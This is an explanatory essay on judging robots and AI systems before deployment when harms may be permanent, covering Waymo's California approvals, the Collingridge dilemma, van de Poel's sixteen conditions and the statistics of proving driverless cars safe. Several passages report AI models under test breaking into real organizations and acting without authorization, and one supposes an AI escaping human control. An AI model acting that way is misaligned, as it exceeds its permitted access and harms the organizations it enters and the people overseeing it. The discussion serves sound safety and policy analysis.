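# Evaluating untested robots and AI systems before deployment when harms may be irreversible

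## What it means to judge an untested machine, and what makes a harm irreversible

Somebody must decide whether to put each new robot or AI system into public use. The maker usually tests it first, but some effects appear only when people use it, and some of the harm it may do is permanent. Whoever decides therefore has incomplete evidence and may not be able to undo a mistake. Regulators have faced versions of this problem with cars, nuclear reactors and aircraft. Today it is easiest to see with driverless taxis and the largest AI models, which the industry calls frontier models.

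Two decisions from 2026 show what is at stake. In August the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed the robotaxi company Waymo to extend its driverless service to new parts of the state, including San Diego, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai. Huneycutt (2026) of the Commission explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that two agencies had to agree. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It grants a permit only if it finds that they pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The permit covers an "operational design domain", the places and conditions for which the maker designed the cars. The DMV approved Waymo's larger domain in November 2025. The Commission's staff then had the narrower job of checking Waymo's plan for protecting passengers.

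San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. The staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures. But the staff ruled the agency's objection out of scope because road safety is the responsibility of the DMV, which had given its approval a month before the outage.

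The other decision went the opposite way. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that on September 28 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it was delaying a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", a standard that OpenAI had set itself.

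### Deployment, evaluation and the gap between them

Deployment means putting a system to work where its actions can affect people outside the test team. Pre-deployment evaluation is any test, simulation or analysis meant to inform the decision whether to deploy. In practice the two overlap, because an evaluation can also put outsiders at risk. According to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), the company spent months validating its cars on local streets before it took public riders in San Diego. Everyone else on those streets shared the risk of the test.

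With AI models, the overlap has been less intentional. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists several cases in which a model under test reached real organizations. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude model had hacked three organizations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access during a similar test. Testing is therefore not always harmless, and a dangerous enough system needs a safety judgement before testing as well as after it.

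A company may also deploy a model internally, for its own engineers to use, long before selling it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to cover that stage too. His proposal would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

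An evaluation also has to establish exactly what the tests covered. Waymo (2026) reports that its driving system had driven 270 million autonomous miles as of September 2026. That is a long record for a component, but the Ojai vehicle that contains it is a newer system, and a fleet of Ojais in San Diego is a newer system in a new setting. Waymo tries to extend its evidence to each new city by comparing the cars' driving with a proven baseline, looking for local peculiarities, and adjusting the software where necessary, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). The company says it finds fewer such peculiarities with every city. In San Diego and three other cities, it also carried employees without a driver before admitting the public.

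This is a sensible procedure, and it should work well for anything that shows up in ordinary driving, such as an odd junction or an unfamiliar road sign. The transit agency was worried about a whole fleet stopping at once in a blackout, with some cars on trolley tracks. That would be a problem for the entire city, whereas one stopped car is a nuisance, and months of trial driving would probably not reveal it unless the power happened to fail. Tests of AI models can miss hazards in the same way. Persistence looks like an improvement in a test that counts completed tasks, but it becomes a hazard when completing the task requires entering a computer that the model has no permission to enter.

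### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic account of why it is hard to deploy a machine and fix problems as they appear comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them while they can still change it. Early on, they can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

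Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Those effects are well known today, but change is now hard because technologies come to depend on one another, and changing one means changing many others. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason: over time, more people and firms have a stake in the technology, and they resist control.

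Rules made early are still made without enough information. Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots* gives a small example. Some American states passed laws on delivery robots that applied to machines with wheels. When Boston Dynamics later released Spot, which walks on legs, the laws did not cover it.

Collingridge thought nobody could list the possible outcomes of a new technology, let alone assign probabilities to them, so he saw no hope in forecasting the outcomes and picking the option with the highest expected gain, as decision theorists would. He called this condition deciding under ignorance, and his remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is highly "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage, and when they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. This requires continuously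 monitoring the decision's real consequences to find errors.

Genus and Stirling's 2018 paper *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews what the remedy involves in practice. Decision-makers should keep several technical options alive. When they can't tell how much a correction would cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, since they lose less money if the choice turns out badly. They should also prefer many small units to a few huge ones, because large scale saves money when everything goes to plan but makes errors slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

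Flexibility also costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge tells people to pay for corrigibility before they can know whether it is worth the money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have said what monitoring for it would cost, or whether the damage would be bad enough to justify the monitoring. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to favor the flexible path, and one might as well choose at random. He thinks, though, that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies sit somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. While knowledge is scarce, he says, developers should make sure that at least some of the paths they pursue are easy to correct.

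Croy seems right that the remedy needs some foresight to work, but the amount of foresight available depends on the machine. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have done fairly well with new technologies whose harms arise through familiar mechanisms, such as emissions from combustion. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where possible accidents are hard to calculate but engineers can build in layers of protection and a small number of competent operators can learn from each failure. The article finds more trouble where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people react to the technology, or where its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Robotaxi crashes are mostly familiar, since people have studied collisions for a century and know how to count them. Frontier AI models closely fit the article's description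 of the harder cases.

### Four ways for a harm to become irreversible

Collingridge's remedy also assumes that somebody can correct the mistake. An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo or fully compensate for.

In the simplest case, the damage itself is irreversible. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the company may be able to find the fault and repair every car in the fleet the same day, but it can't undo the death. Most robotaxi crashes are much less serious. Around 80% of those reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). An insurer can pay for a dented bumper, so the case for caution rests on the few crashes that cause irreversible harm.

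Copying can also make a harm irreversible. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it operates, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A company can switch off a model if it has kept the weights on its own machines, but once it publishes them, others can download and copy them, and the company can't recall those copies. Theft has the same result, which is one reason Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, as Mathur reports.

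Dependence makes a harm hard to reverse more slowly. A committee of San Diego's taxi trade told the Commission that driverless cars would threaten the industry's long-term survival. Suppose it is right, and ten years from now the city finds a serious fault in the robotaxis. By then there may be few taxis left to replace them, and people who gave up their own cars would have no easy way to get to work. Only the cost would prevent the city from withdrawing the robotaxis. This is Collingridge's entrenchment, and it is a matter of degree, since a society willing to pay enough can usually end its dependence.

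Lastly, a catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it, as would happen if an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone. How likely that is remains much disputed, but whatever the odds, monitoring for errors is useful only if someone survives to read the results. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a milder version of this point about pollution, that letting regulation lag behind and then catch up counts as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

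### Recalling the machine does not undo the harm

A deployment can do irreversible harm even if the company can stop it, though people often cite that ability in the deployment's defense. Waymo has recalled its cars over a safety issue, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's cars take up public charging stations in San Diego County. The company can reverse both that deployment and its harm by sending the cars elsewhere. A fatal crash is irreversible even if the company then withdraws its cars. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible deployment, even if the first misuse is a petty fraud that a bank refunds.

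Some arithmetic shows what a recall can achieve. Suppose that a fleet drives *m* miles a day, that a hidden fault kills *r* people per mile, and that *d* days pass before the company notices and withdraws the cars. The expected number of deaths is

*m × r × d*.

At a million miles a day and one death per 50 million miles, a hundred days of delay results in two deaths. The recall prevents further deaths but can't undo those two. Quick discovery, Collingridge's first requirement, reduces *d*, and starting with fewer cars reduces *m*. Total harms can rise even as the rate of harm falls. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023, yet crashes involving its taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 because the fleet was growing.

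One question is what anyone can know about a machine without deploying it. Some philosophers would answer "not enough", and regard the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment on the people it affects. Another question is how to make decisions when a mistake would be permanent. The main ideas here are the precautionary principle and option value. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is proof. Option value is what one gains by keeping a choice open until more is known.

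Fear and speculation can affect both the testing and the decision to deploy. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

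## The argument that only use can show what a technology does

The case for deploying a machine that nobody fully understands yet rests on a claim about knowledge. In outline:

1. What a technology does depends partly on how people adapt to it.
2. A laboratory can't reproduce that adaptation, which takes many people, real stakes and a long time.
3. Testers look for the hazards they have thought of, and some hazards have occurred to nobody.
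4. Therefore some knowledge of what a technology does comes only from its use.

Robotaxis illustrate the first two premises. Suppose people in a city learn that robotaxis always brake for anyone in the road. Some may start to cross without looking, and a few may then step out in front of an ordinary car. Engineers can measure braking distance on a closed track, but no amount of track testing would show how pedestrians behave after two years of living with robotaxis.

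*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) illustrates the third premise with the iPhone. When Apple launched it in 2007, people could speculate about its social effects but could not usefully predict or measure many of them, and some effects were completely unknown. A new cancer drug, by contrast, would have needed a decade of trials before reaching the market.

### From engineering ethics to iterative deployment

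In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel traces the idea in engineering ethics to a 1983 textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation because engineers can't reliably predict its effects. They concluded that engineers need something like the informed consent that doctors obtain from patients in a trial.

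Scientists are supposed to keep the risks of producing knowledge inside the laboratory. The German sociologists Krohn and Weyer argued in *Gesellschaft als Labor* ("Society as a Laboratory") that new technologies often amount to "implicit experiments" in which society bears the risk of a wrong theory or a failed trial, and the results become an irreversible part of society's development.

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people haven't operated it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, qualified, but a bridge of a familiar design doesn't. The line is blurry, and Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* treats even a new bridge as experimental to some degree.

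Van de Poel argues that even careful forecasts will probably miss some of a technology's effects, so introducing it is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one. He would rather people run the experiment deliberately, in small steps, and watch what happens. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reforms to revolutionary ones because people can learn from a small mistake.

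OpenAI applies similar reasoning in a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it, and improves the safeguards for the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around March 2025, presents this as a change of mind. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated its models with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and at first withheld one called GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and it can learn from each how to make the next one safe. On this view, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its own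 history.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument more bluntly in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025. Asked about misuse of ChatGPT, for example to develop biological weapons, he said the risks were real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn" (Keegan, *Altman*, 2025). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote more of his answer in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), including a version of the third premise, that some long-term risks are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model". Altman had acted on this view before. He told Bloomberg that he had released the first ChatGPT against the advice of his team, who thought it wasn't ready.

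### What the premises support

The premises show that some facts about a technology can be learned only through deployment. Altman's "only way" is a much stronger claim, and his own example, biological weapons, counts against it. These weapons are already on the testers' list, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. In a secure laboratory, experts can ask a model for help with a weapon and judge how useful its answers are. To learn the same thing from use, the company would have to wait for somebody to try making a weapon with the model's help.

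OpenAI's written policy is more cautious than its chief executive's statements. According to the post, the company tests models in secure environments to find dangerous behavior before it appears in the world.

The argument also leaves open how much deployment is necessary. Guerreiro and his co-authors, who are economists, build a model in which a developer first releases an algorithm to *μ* people. The chance that this release produces information about the algorithm's harms is

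*π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α*,

where *κ* is the number of users at which learning becomes certain and *α* is a number below one. If *α* is 0.5, a release to 1% of *κ* has a 10% chance of producing the information. If *α* is 0.1, the chance is 63%. Nobody knows the true value, and it presumably differs from hazard to hazard. A chatbot that insults people will give itself away to its first hundred users, whereas a whole profession's loss of skill might show only after most of its members had come to rely on the chatbot.

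People can also use a technology without learning what they need to know about it. Van de Poel points out that the world has more than fifty years of experience with nuclear power, which is still very little when the waste must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this problem by treating the harm in the first period as the long-run harm plus a random error. Little harm in the first period is therefore some evidence that a product is safe, but it may be misleading.

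Even where deployment is the only way to find something out, that alone doesn't make it permissible. Only a trial in people can show what a drug does to people, but medical researchers still need consent, independent review and a good reason to expect a benefit. The value of the knowledge must be weighed against the interests of everyone who might be hurt.

### The people in the experiment did not agree to it

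A robotaxi passenger chooses to use the technology, but a cyclist in the next lane does not, and neither does someone who receives a fraudulent email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot.

Van de Poel accepts that this matters but thinks individual consent can't be the answer. Nobody can list everyone whom a new technology will affect. Even with a complete list, each person on it could veto the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because patients usually bear their own risks, so one patient can refuse a drug without stopping another from taking it. But a city that allows robotaxis exposes all its cyclists to them, including those who would refuse. Consent also has to be informed, and the experiment is needed precisely because some of the information doesn't exist yet.

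Martin and Schinzinger had anticipated part of this. They said that where engineers can't identify the individuals, it is enough to publish the relevant information in plain language and get agreement from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member can still veto the experiment, but if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent. He would instead have a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, with added protections for people the majority might otherwise sacrifice.

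This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every individual agree, but it doesn't justify a company asking nobody. Waymo at least needed approval from public agencies to expand in California, whereas OpenAI alone decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay may well have been wise, but the public had no formal say in it and would have had none if OpenAI had gone ahead.

### Nobody learns without watching, and watching is hard

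Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, gives two reasons for treating a new technology as an experiment: experimenters monitor the results closely, and they can usually stop. A company that releases a product and waits for complaints does little monitoring, so it learns mostly about harms that bother its customers. It hears less about harms to people who don't know the product was involved.

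Kroes doubts that even a well-monitored deployment is an experiment in the ordinary sense. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, keeps it the same throughout, and controls the conditions. A transport network or a power grid includes operators, laws and customers as well as machinery, and nobody stands outside it. Operators may go on strike, or break a protocol because following it seems wrong. People inside the system also redesign parts of it during use, which Kroes argues makes it unclear what anyone is learning about. His point applies to any robotaxi company that updates its software while its fleet expands, because its safety record combines the results of many slightly different cars.

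One defense is to accept a looser kind of experiment. Kroes describes the "design experiment", in which practitioners repeatedly try something, see how it works, and refine it, without isolating any single cause. They can't prove a hypothesis this way, but they can still improve the product.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures its existing tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the safeguards, and restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior, so testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

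The account is OpenAI's own, but it believably illustrates the third premise. The use it describes differed greatly from a product release, because it was internal and the company was monitoring the model and could cut off access.

### A lesson that comes after the harm

Like a recall, learning from use may save others after a fatal accident, but it comes too late for the person who died.

Altman's answer has been to start early, while mistakes are small. In an interview for *On With Kara Swisher* after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Swisher noted that he kept saying it was better to test gradually while the stakes were relatively low, and asked why they weren't already high. "Relatively is the key word," he replied. OpenAI's post adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt. A company that kept its models secret for years would eventually release a much stronger one to an unprepared public.

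These are serious replies, but they assume that the next system will be enough like the current one for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The replies also assume that the stakes will stay low while people learn, and Altman no longer talks as if they will. In September 2026 he said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

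OpenAI's post acknowledges that some failures could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". As risks grow, the company may restrict a model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The policy therefore limits learning from use, though OpenAI decides when a model has reached that limit. Economic models suggest a similar limit. Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing on users is valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. They cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which learning can justify faster adoption, also when adoption is reversible.

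### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel answers all these objections with a set of conditions for an acceptable experiment. He began with three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments, the Helsinki Declaration, and the American Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He then rewrote the rules to fit technologies whose risks may be unknown and may fall on whole groups.

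Suppose a company wants to use mobile robots to bring shelves to the workers who pick and pack orders in a warehouse. The table gives each of van de Poel's conditions and one way the company might meet it.

| Principle | Condition | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | The company first tests braking, lifting and sensors in an empty building. |
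| | 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with respect for privacy | It records injuries and near misses, but doesn't use the robots' cameras to time workers' breaks. |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Any supervisor can halt the robots, and managers accept late orders when one does. |
| | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | The robots move slowly near people and keep to marked lanes. |
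| | 5. Conscious scaling up | They start in one aisle on one shift. |
| | 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | The company keeps its old shelves and carts during the trial. |
| | 7. No damage to resilience | Enough workers stay in practice to ship orders by hand. |
| Beneficence | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | The company has grounds to expect fewer back injuries, say, as well as lower costs. |
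| | 9. Clear responsibilities | One named manager decides when to stop, and the contract settles whether the maker or the warehouse investigates an accident. |
| Autonomy | 10. Informed subjects | Workers hear what the robots do and what nobody knows yet. |
| | 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | A public safety regulator approves the trial. |
| | 12. Influence for the subjects | Workers' representatives help to set speeds and stopping rules. |
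| | 13. A right to withdraw | A worker can move to an area without robots and keep the same pay. |
| Justice | 14. Protection of vulnerable subjects | Temporary staff, who may be afraid to complain, don't get the riskiest posts. |
| | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Workers share in the gains if output rises. |
| | 16. Reversibility of harm, or else compensation | The company designs out permanent injuries where it can, and pays for those that still happen. |

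A careful employer would do much of this anyway. The right to withdraw is harder to provide, because it is worth little to a worker whose only alternative is a worse job or none. Flexibility may also be expensive, since the company might save the most money by rebuilding the whole warehouse around the robots. People could then no longer easily take over, which would be a small-scale example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

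The warehouse example also shows why the conditions must be met together. Suppose the robots bring shelves so quickly that workers make the same reaching movement all day, and their shoulders begin to hurt after six months. Tests in an empty building would never reveal this. Monitoring would, but only if the company records sore shoulders as well as collisions and workers can report them without fear. The company could then slow the robots down before installing them everywhere.

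Condition 8 is weaker than its medical counterpart, which requires researchers to show that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Van de Poel drops that test because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh the two, and asks only for a reasonable expectation of some benefit. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, had raised a related objection to van de Poel's general approach, saying that it would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Van de Poel answered him in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). Peterson's worry has some force, because a city could run a careful and popular trial of cameras that identify every passer-by and might still be wrong to want them.

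There is little evidence on how well the approach works. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, nobody has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as ongoing experiments, at least in an institutionalized form. The conditions seem reasonable, but nobody can yet show that companies following them do less harm than companies that only obey ordinary safety law.

### Why a general-purpose AI model is harder

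The warehouse has walls, a list of employees and an off switch, whereas a general-purpose model may have millions of users who use it in ways its developer never considered. The model also affects many people who don't use it.

If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can meet much of conditions 2, 3 and 5 by adding users in groups, monitoring how they use the model, and withdrawing it if necessary. Publishing the weights immediately removes most of this control.

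The right to withdraw is probably the hardest condition to meet in either case. A student can refuse to use a chatbot, but she can't opt out of exams that her teachers have redesigned because other students use one. Informing the subjects is also difficult, because the developer doesn't know who they all are or what to warn them about. Responsibility is split among the developer, the businesses that build products on the model, and their customers. Democratic approval, by contrast, is hard to get only where no public body exists to give it, since nothing about the technology prevents such a body from approving a model before release.

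The most detailed attempt to adapt the framework to AI covers education alone. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, a paper that van de Poel co-wrote, turn the sixteen conditions into four procedures for researchers and ethics committees:

- **Gradual testing.** Researchers try a prototype in a controlled setting, then run a field experiment, and then repeat it with a representative sample.
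- **Detection of side effects.** Researchers look for harms such as dependence on the software, and give pupils and teachers an easy way to report problems.
- **Explanation.** Researchers state in advance how they expect the product to work, who is responsible for what, and when they will stop.
- **Democratic oversight.** An advisory council includes students and teachers, and riskier cases go to a public committee.

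The procedures get stricter as the software does more without a teacher, which is rated on a scale of six levels. Gradual testing becomes compulsory at level 4, where the teacher sometimes hands over supervision to the software. At level 6 no teacher supervises, and the public committee must hear the case.

This is workable for a reading tutor or an essay grader, but much less so for a general-purpose model, because the level describes a particular use and the model has many. The same chatbot can suggest comments for a teacher to check and then teach a child alone at home that evening. A committee would have to assess every use separately or treat the whole model as level 6. Dekker and colleagues admit that they haven't fully solved a version of this problem. A language model that gives students feedback can also help them cheat, and researchers and committees may overlook unexpected uses.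 The third premise therefore applies to the ethics committee as much as to the engineers. Dekker and colleagues also accept that trials may take place only after a product is on the market, but think they would still be worthwhile because schools could use the results to decide what to adopt.

### What the conditions require when harm is permanent

Under condition 16, a company should avoid irreversible harm if possible and compensate people when it happens anyway. This is weaker than some of the medical rules behind it, such as the Nuremberg Code's requirement that experimenters avoid death and disabling injury. Van de Poel relaxes that requirement to a duty to contain risks as far as is reasonably possible, because developers of a new technology usually can't rule out particular harms. He is probably right, since a ban on any chance of death would have kept every car off the road. But compensation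 is a poor substitute for preventing a death, because the person who died can't receive it.

Conditions that limit how much permanent harm can happen before anyone reacts offer better protection. A company that starts its warehouse robots in one aisle and investigates every near miss may find a hidden fault before it kills anyone.

Starting small doesn't help when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Once someone has downloaded a model's published weights, the developer can't meet condition 3, and it can contain the risk under condition 4 only through what it did to the model beforehand. If the disaster were large enough, there might be nobody able to pay the compensation.

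Van de Poel doesn't say which of his conditions can never be overridden. He treats them as prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* asks whether some of them are essential to any legitimate experiment. Conditions 3 and 4, which cover stopping and containment, should be essential when harm is both permanent and able to spread. A company can reasonably accept some lock-in for a large benefit and pay to undo it if the decision turns out badly, but it has no such remedy if it gives up the ability to stop. If it can neither stop nor contain such a harm, it has to rely on condition 1 and learn what it can by other means before anyone uses the system.

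## How much testing it takes to show that a robot is safe

The simplest way to test a robot before deployment is to run it for a long time and count the people it hurts. Whether a count of zero shows that the robot is safe depends on how long the test lasted.

Call the tolerated rate of harm *r*, for example one serious injury per million hours. A robot that does harm at exactly this rate gets through one hour without an accident with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* hours with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is small, that is almost the same as *e*^(−*rn*). A more dangerous robot has an even smaller chance of a clean run. The tester therefore picks a confidence level *C* and makes the test so long that a robot at the tolerated rate would get through it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

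*e^(−rn) = 1 − C*, so *n = −ln(1 − C)/r*.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's accident rate is below the tolerated rate, testers must run it without an accident for about three times the average interval between accidents at the tolerated rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99% confidence, the multiple is 4.6.

At 95% confidence, a robot that causes harm at the tolerated rate would pass the test by luck one time in twenty. Passing doesn't make a robot 95% likely to be safe, because that likelihood also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test. The formula also assumes that the rate of harm stays constant, which a software update can change, and that the test resembles real use, which may no longer be true if the robot is used in a new city.

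### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied this formula to driverless cars. In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them

*n* = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles on its own since 2009.

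This is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are really 20% safer than people, and the company wants an 80% chance of proving that they are safer at all, it needs about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars five centuries. If the cars are only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Common harms are much easier to measure. People cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough.

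A test of this length could also kill people, so most people would call it a deployment rather than a test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would kill three people on average. In any test that gives 95% confidence, a machine that causes harm at the tolerated rate would likewise cause it three times on average.

The same arithmetic applies to a home robot that lifts a frail person out of bed. If a regulator tolerates at most one serious injury per million hours, the maker needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. A single robot working continuously would take about 340 years. A thousand robots could finish in about four months, but they would have to work in roughly a thousand homes. The test would also miss faults that appear only with age, such as a joint that wears out after three years and makes the robot drop the person.

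### A crash tells more than a clean run

Showing that a robot is unsafe is much quicker. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driving cars, at the University of Michigan. They began with a kind of driving test in simulation, made up of 14 basic tasks, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. They varied the danger of each case, measured by how hard the car would have to brake, ran every case three times, and failed the software on a task if it crashed even once.

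The driving system passed six of the 14 tests. When somebody crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. It crashed in under 3% of left turns, which still counted as a fail.

Liu and colleagues then ran the software for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with other traffic. They estimated that it crashed 0.003 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles. The average Michigan driver crashes about once every 330,000 miles. A driver that good would have only a 0.1% chance of crashing in the first 330 miles, so a single crash that early is strong evidence that the software is less safe. But to show with 95% confidence that a better program matched the human rate, a tester would need a million miles without a crash, about 3,000 times as far. That test would cover only crashes in general, and most crashes injure nobody.

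The Michigan team also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a physical track. The car passed all ten cases, five with a turning car and five with a child-sized dummy. The team meant only to show that its method works on real cars, and ten passes are too few to show much about the Tesla's safety. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

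A regulator can reasonably reject a robot after a week of testing, but should be suspicious of anyone who wants to approve one that soon.

### Shortcuts and what they assume

Since nobody can drive 275 million miles before releasing a car, developers look for ways to learn more from each mile.

**Simulation** is the cheapest testing method. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash that already kill people, but the simulation can't reveal a new kind that only a robot would cause, because it starts from crashes that human drivers had.

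A simulation also leaves things out. In the Michigan study, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it find them with cameras and lasers. This simplified the test, but it meant the software could never fail to detect a pedestrian, so its true crash rate could be even higher than the estimate. Liu and colleagues say that realistic sensor data and realistic human behavior over long periods are still hard to simulate.

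**Oversampling dangerous situations** makes simulation faster. In ordinary traffic almost every mile is dull, so the Michigan team trained the simulated cars around Autoware to cut in or jump the lights much more often than real drivers do. They then corrected for this with a technique called importance sampling. If *x* is 1 when a test ends in a crash and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated crash rate per test is the average of

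*x × p/q*,

where *p* is the chance of that situation in ordinary traffic and *q* is its chance in the test. Say a certain reckless merge happens on one trip in 100,000, and the simulator stages it on one trip in 100. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The correction is valid only if *p* is right. If the merge happens ten times as often as the model predicts, the estimate of crashes from it will be ten times too low. Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against Michigan's records and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with a real figure of 3.00. That is a good match for crashes between human drivers, but it is weaker evidence about how people behave around driverless cars, which might be different. The simulator also can't oversample hazards that were never included in it.

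The method found faults that nobody had been looking for. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its route around an encroaching car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a list of prepared scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

**Proxies** are common events that stand in for rare ones. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply one death for every 174 reported crashes, so a tester could estimate deaths by counting a robot car's crashes and dividing by 174, but only if those crashes are as deadly as human drivers' crashes. They may be less deadly if the car never speeds, or more deadly if it avoids most crashes by braking well for other cars but doesn't recognize a person lying in the road.

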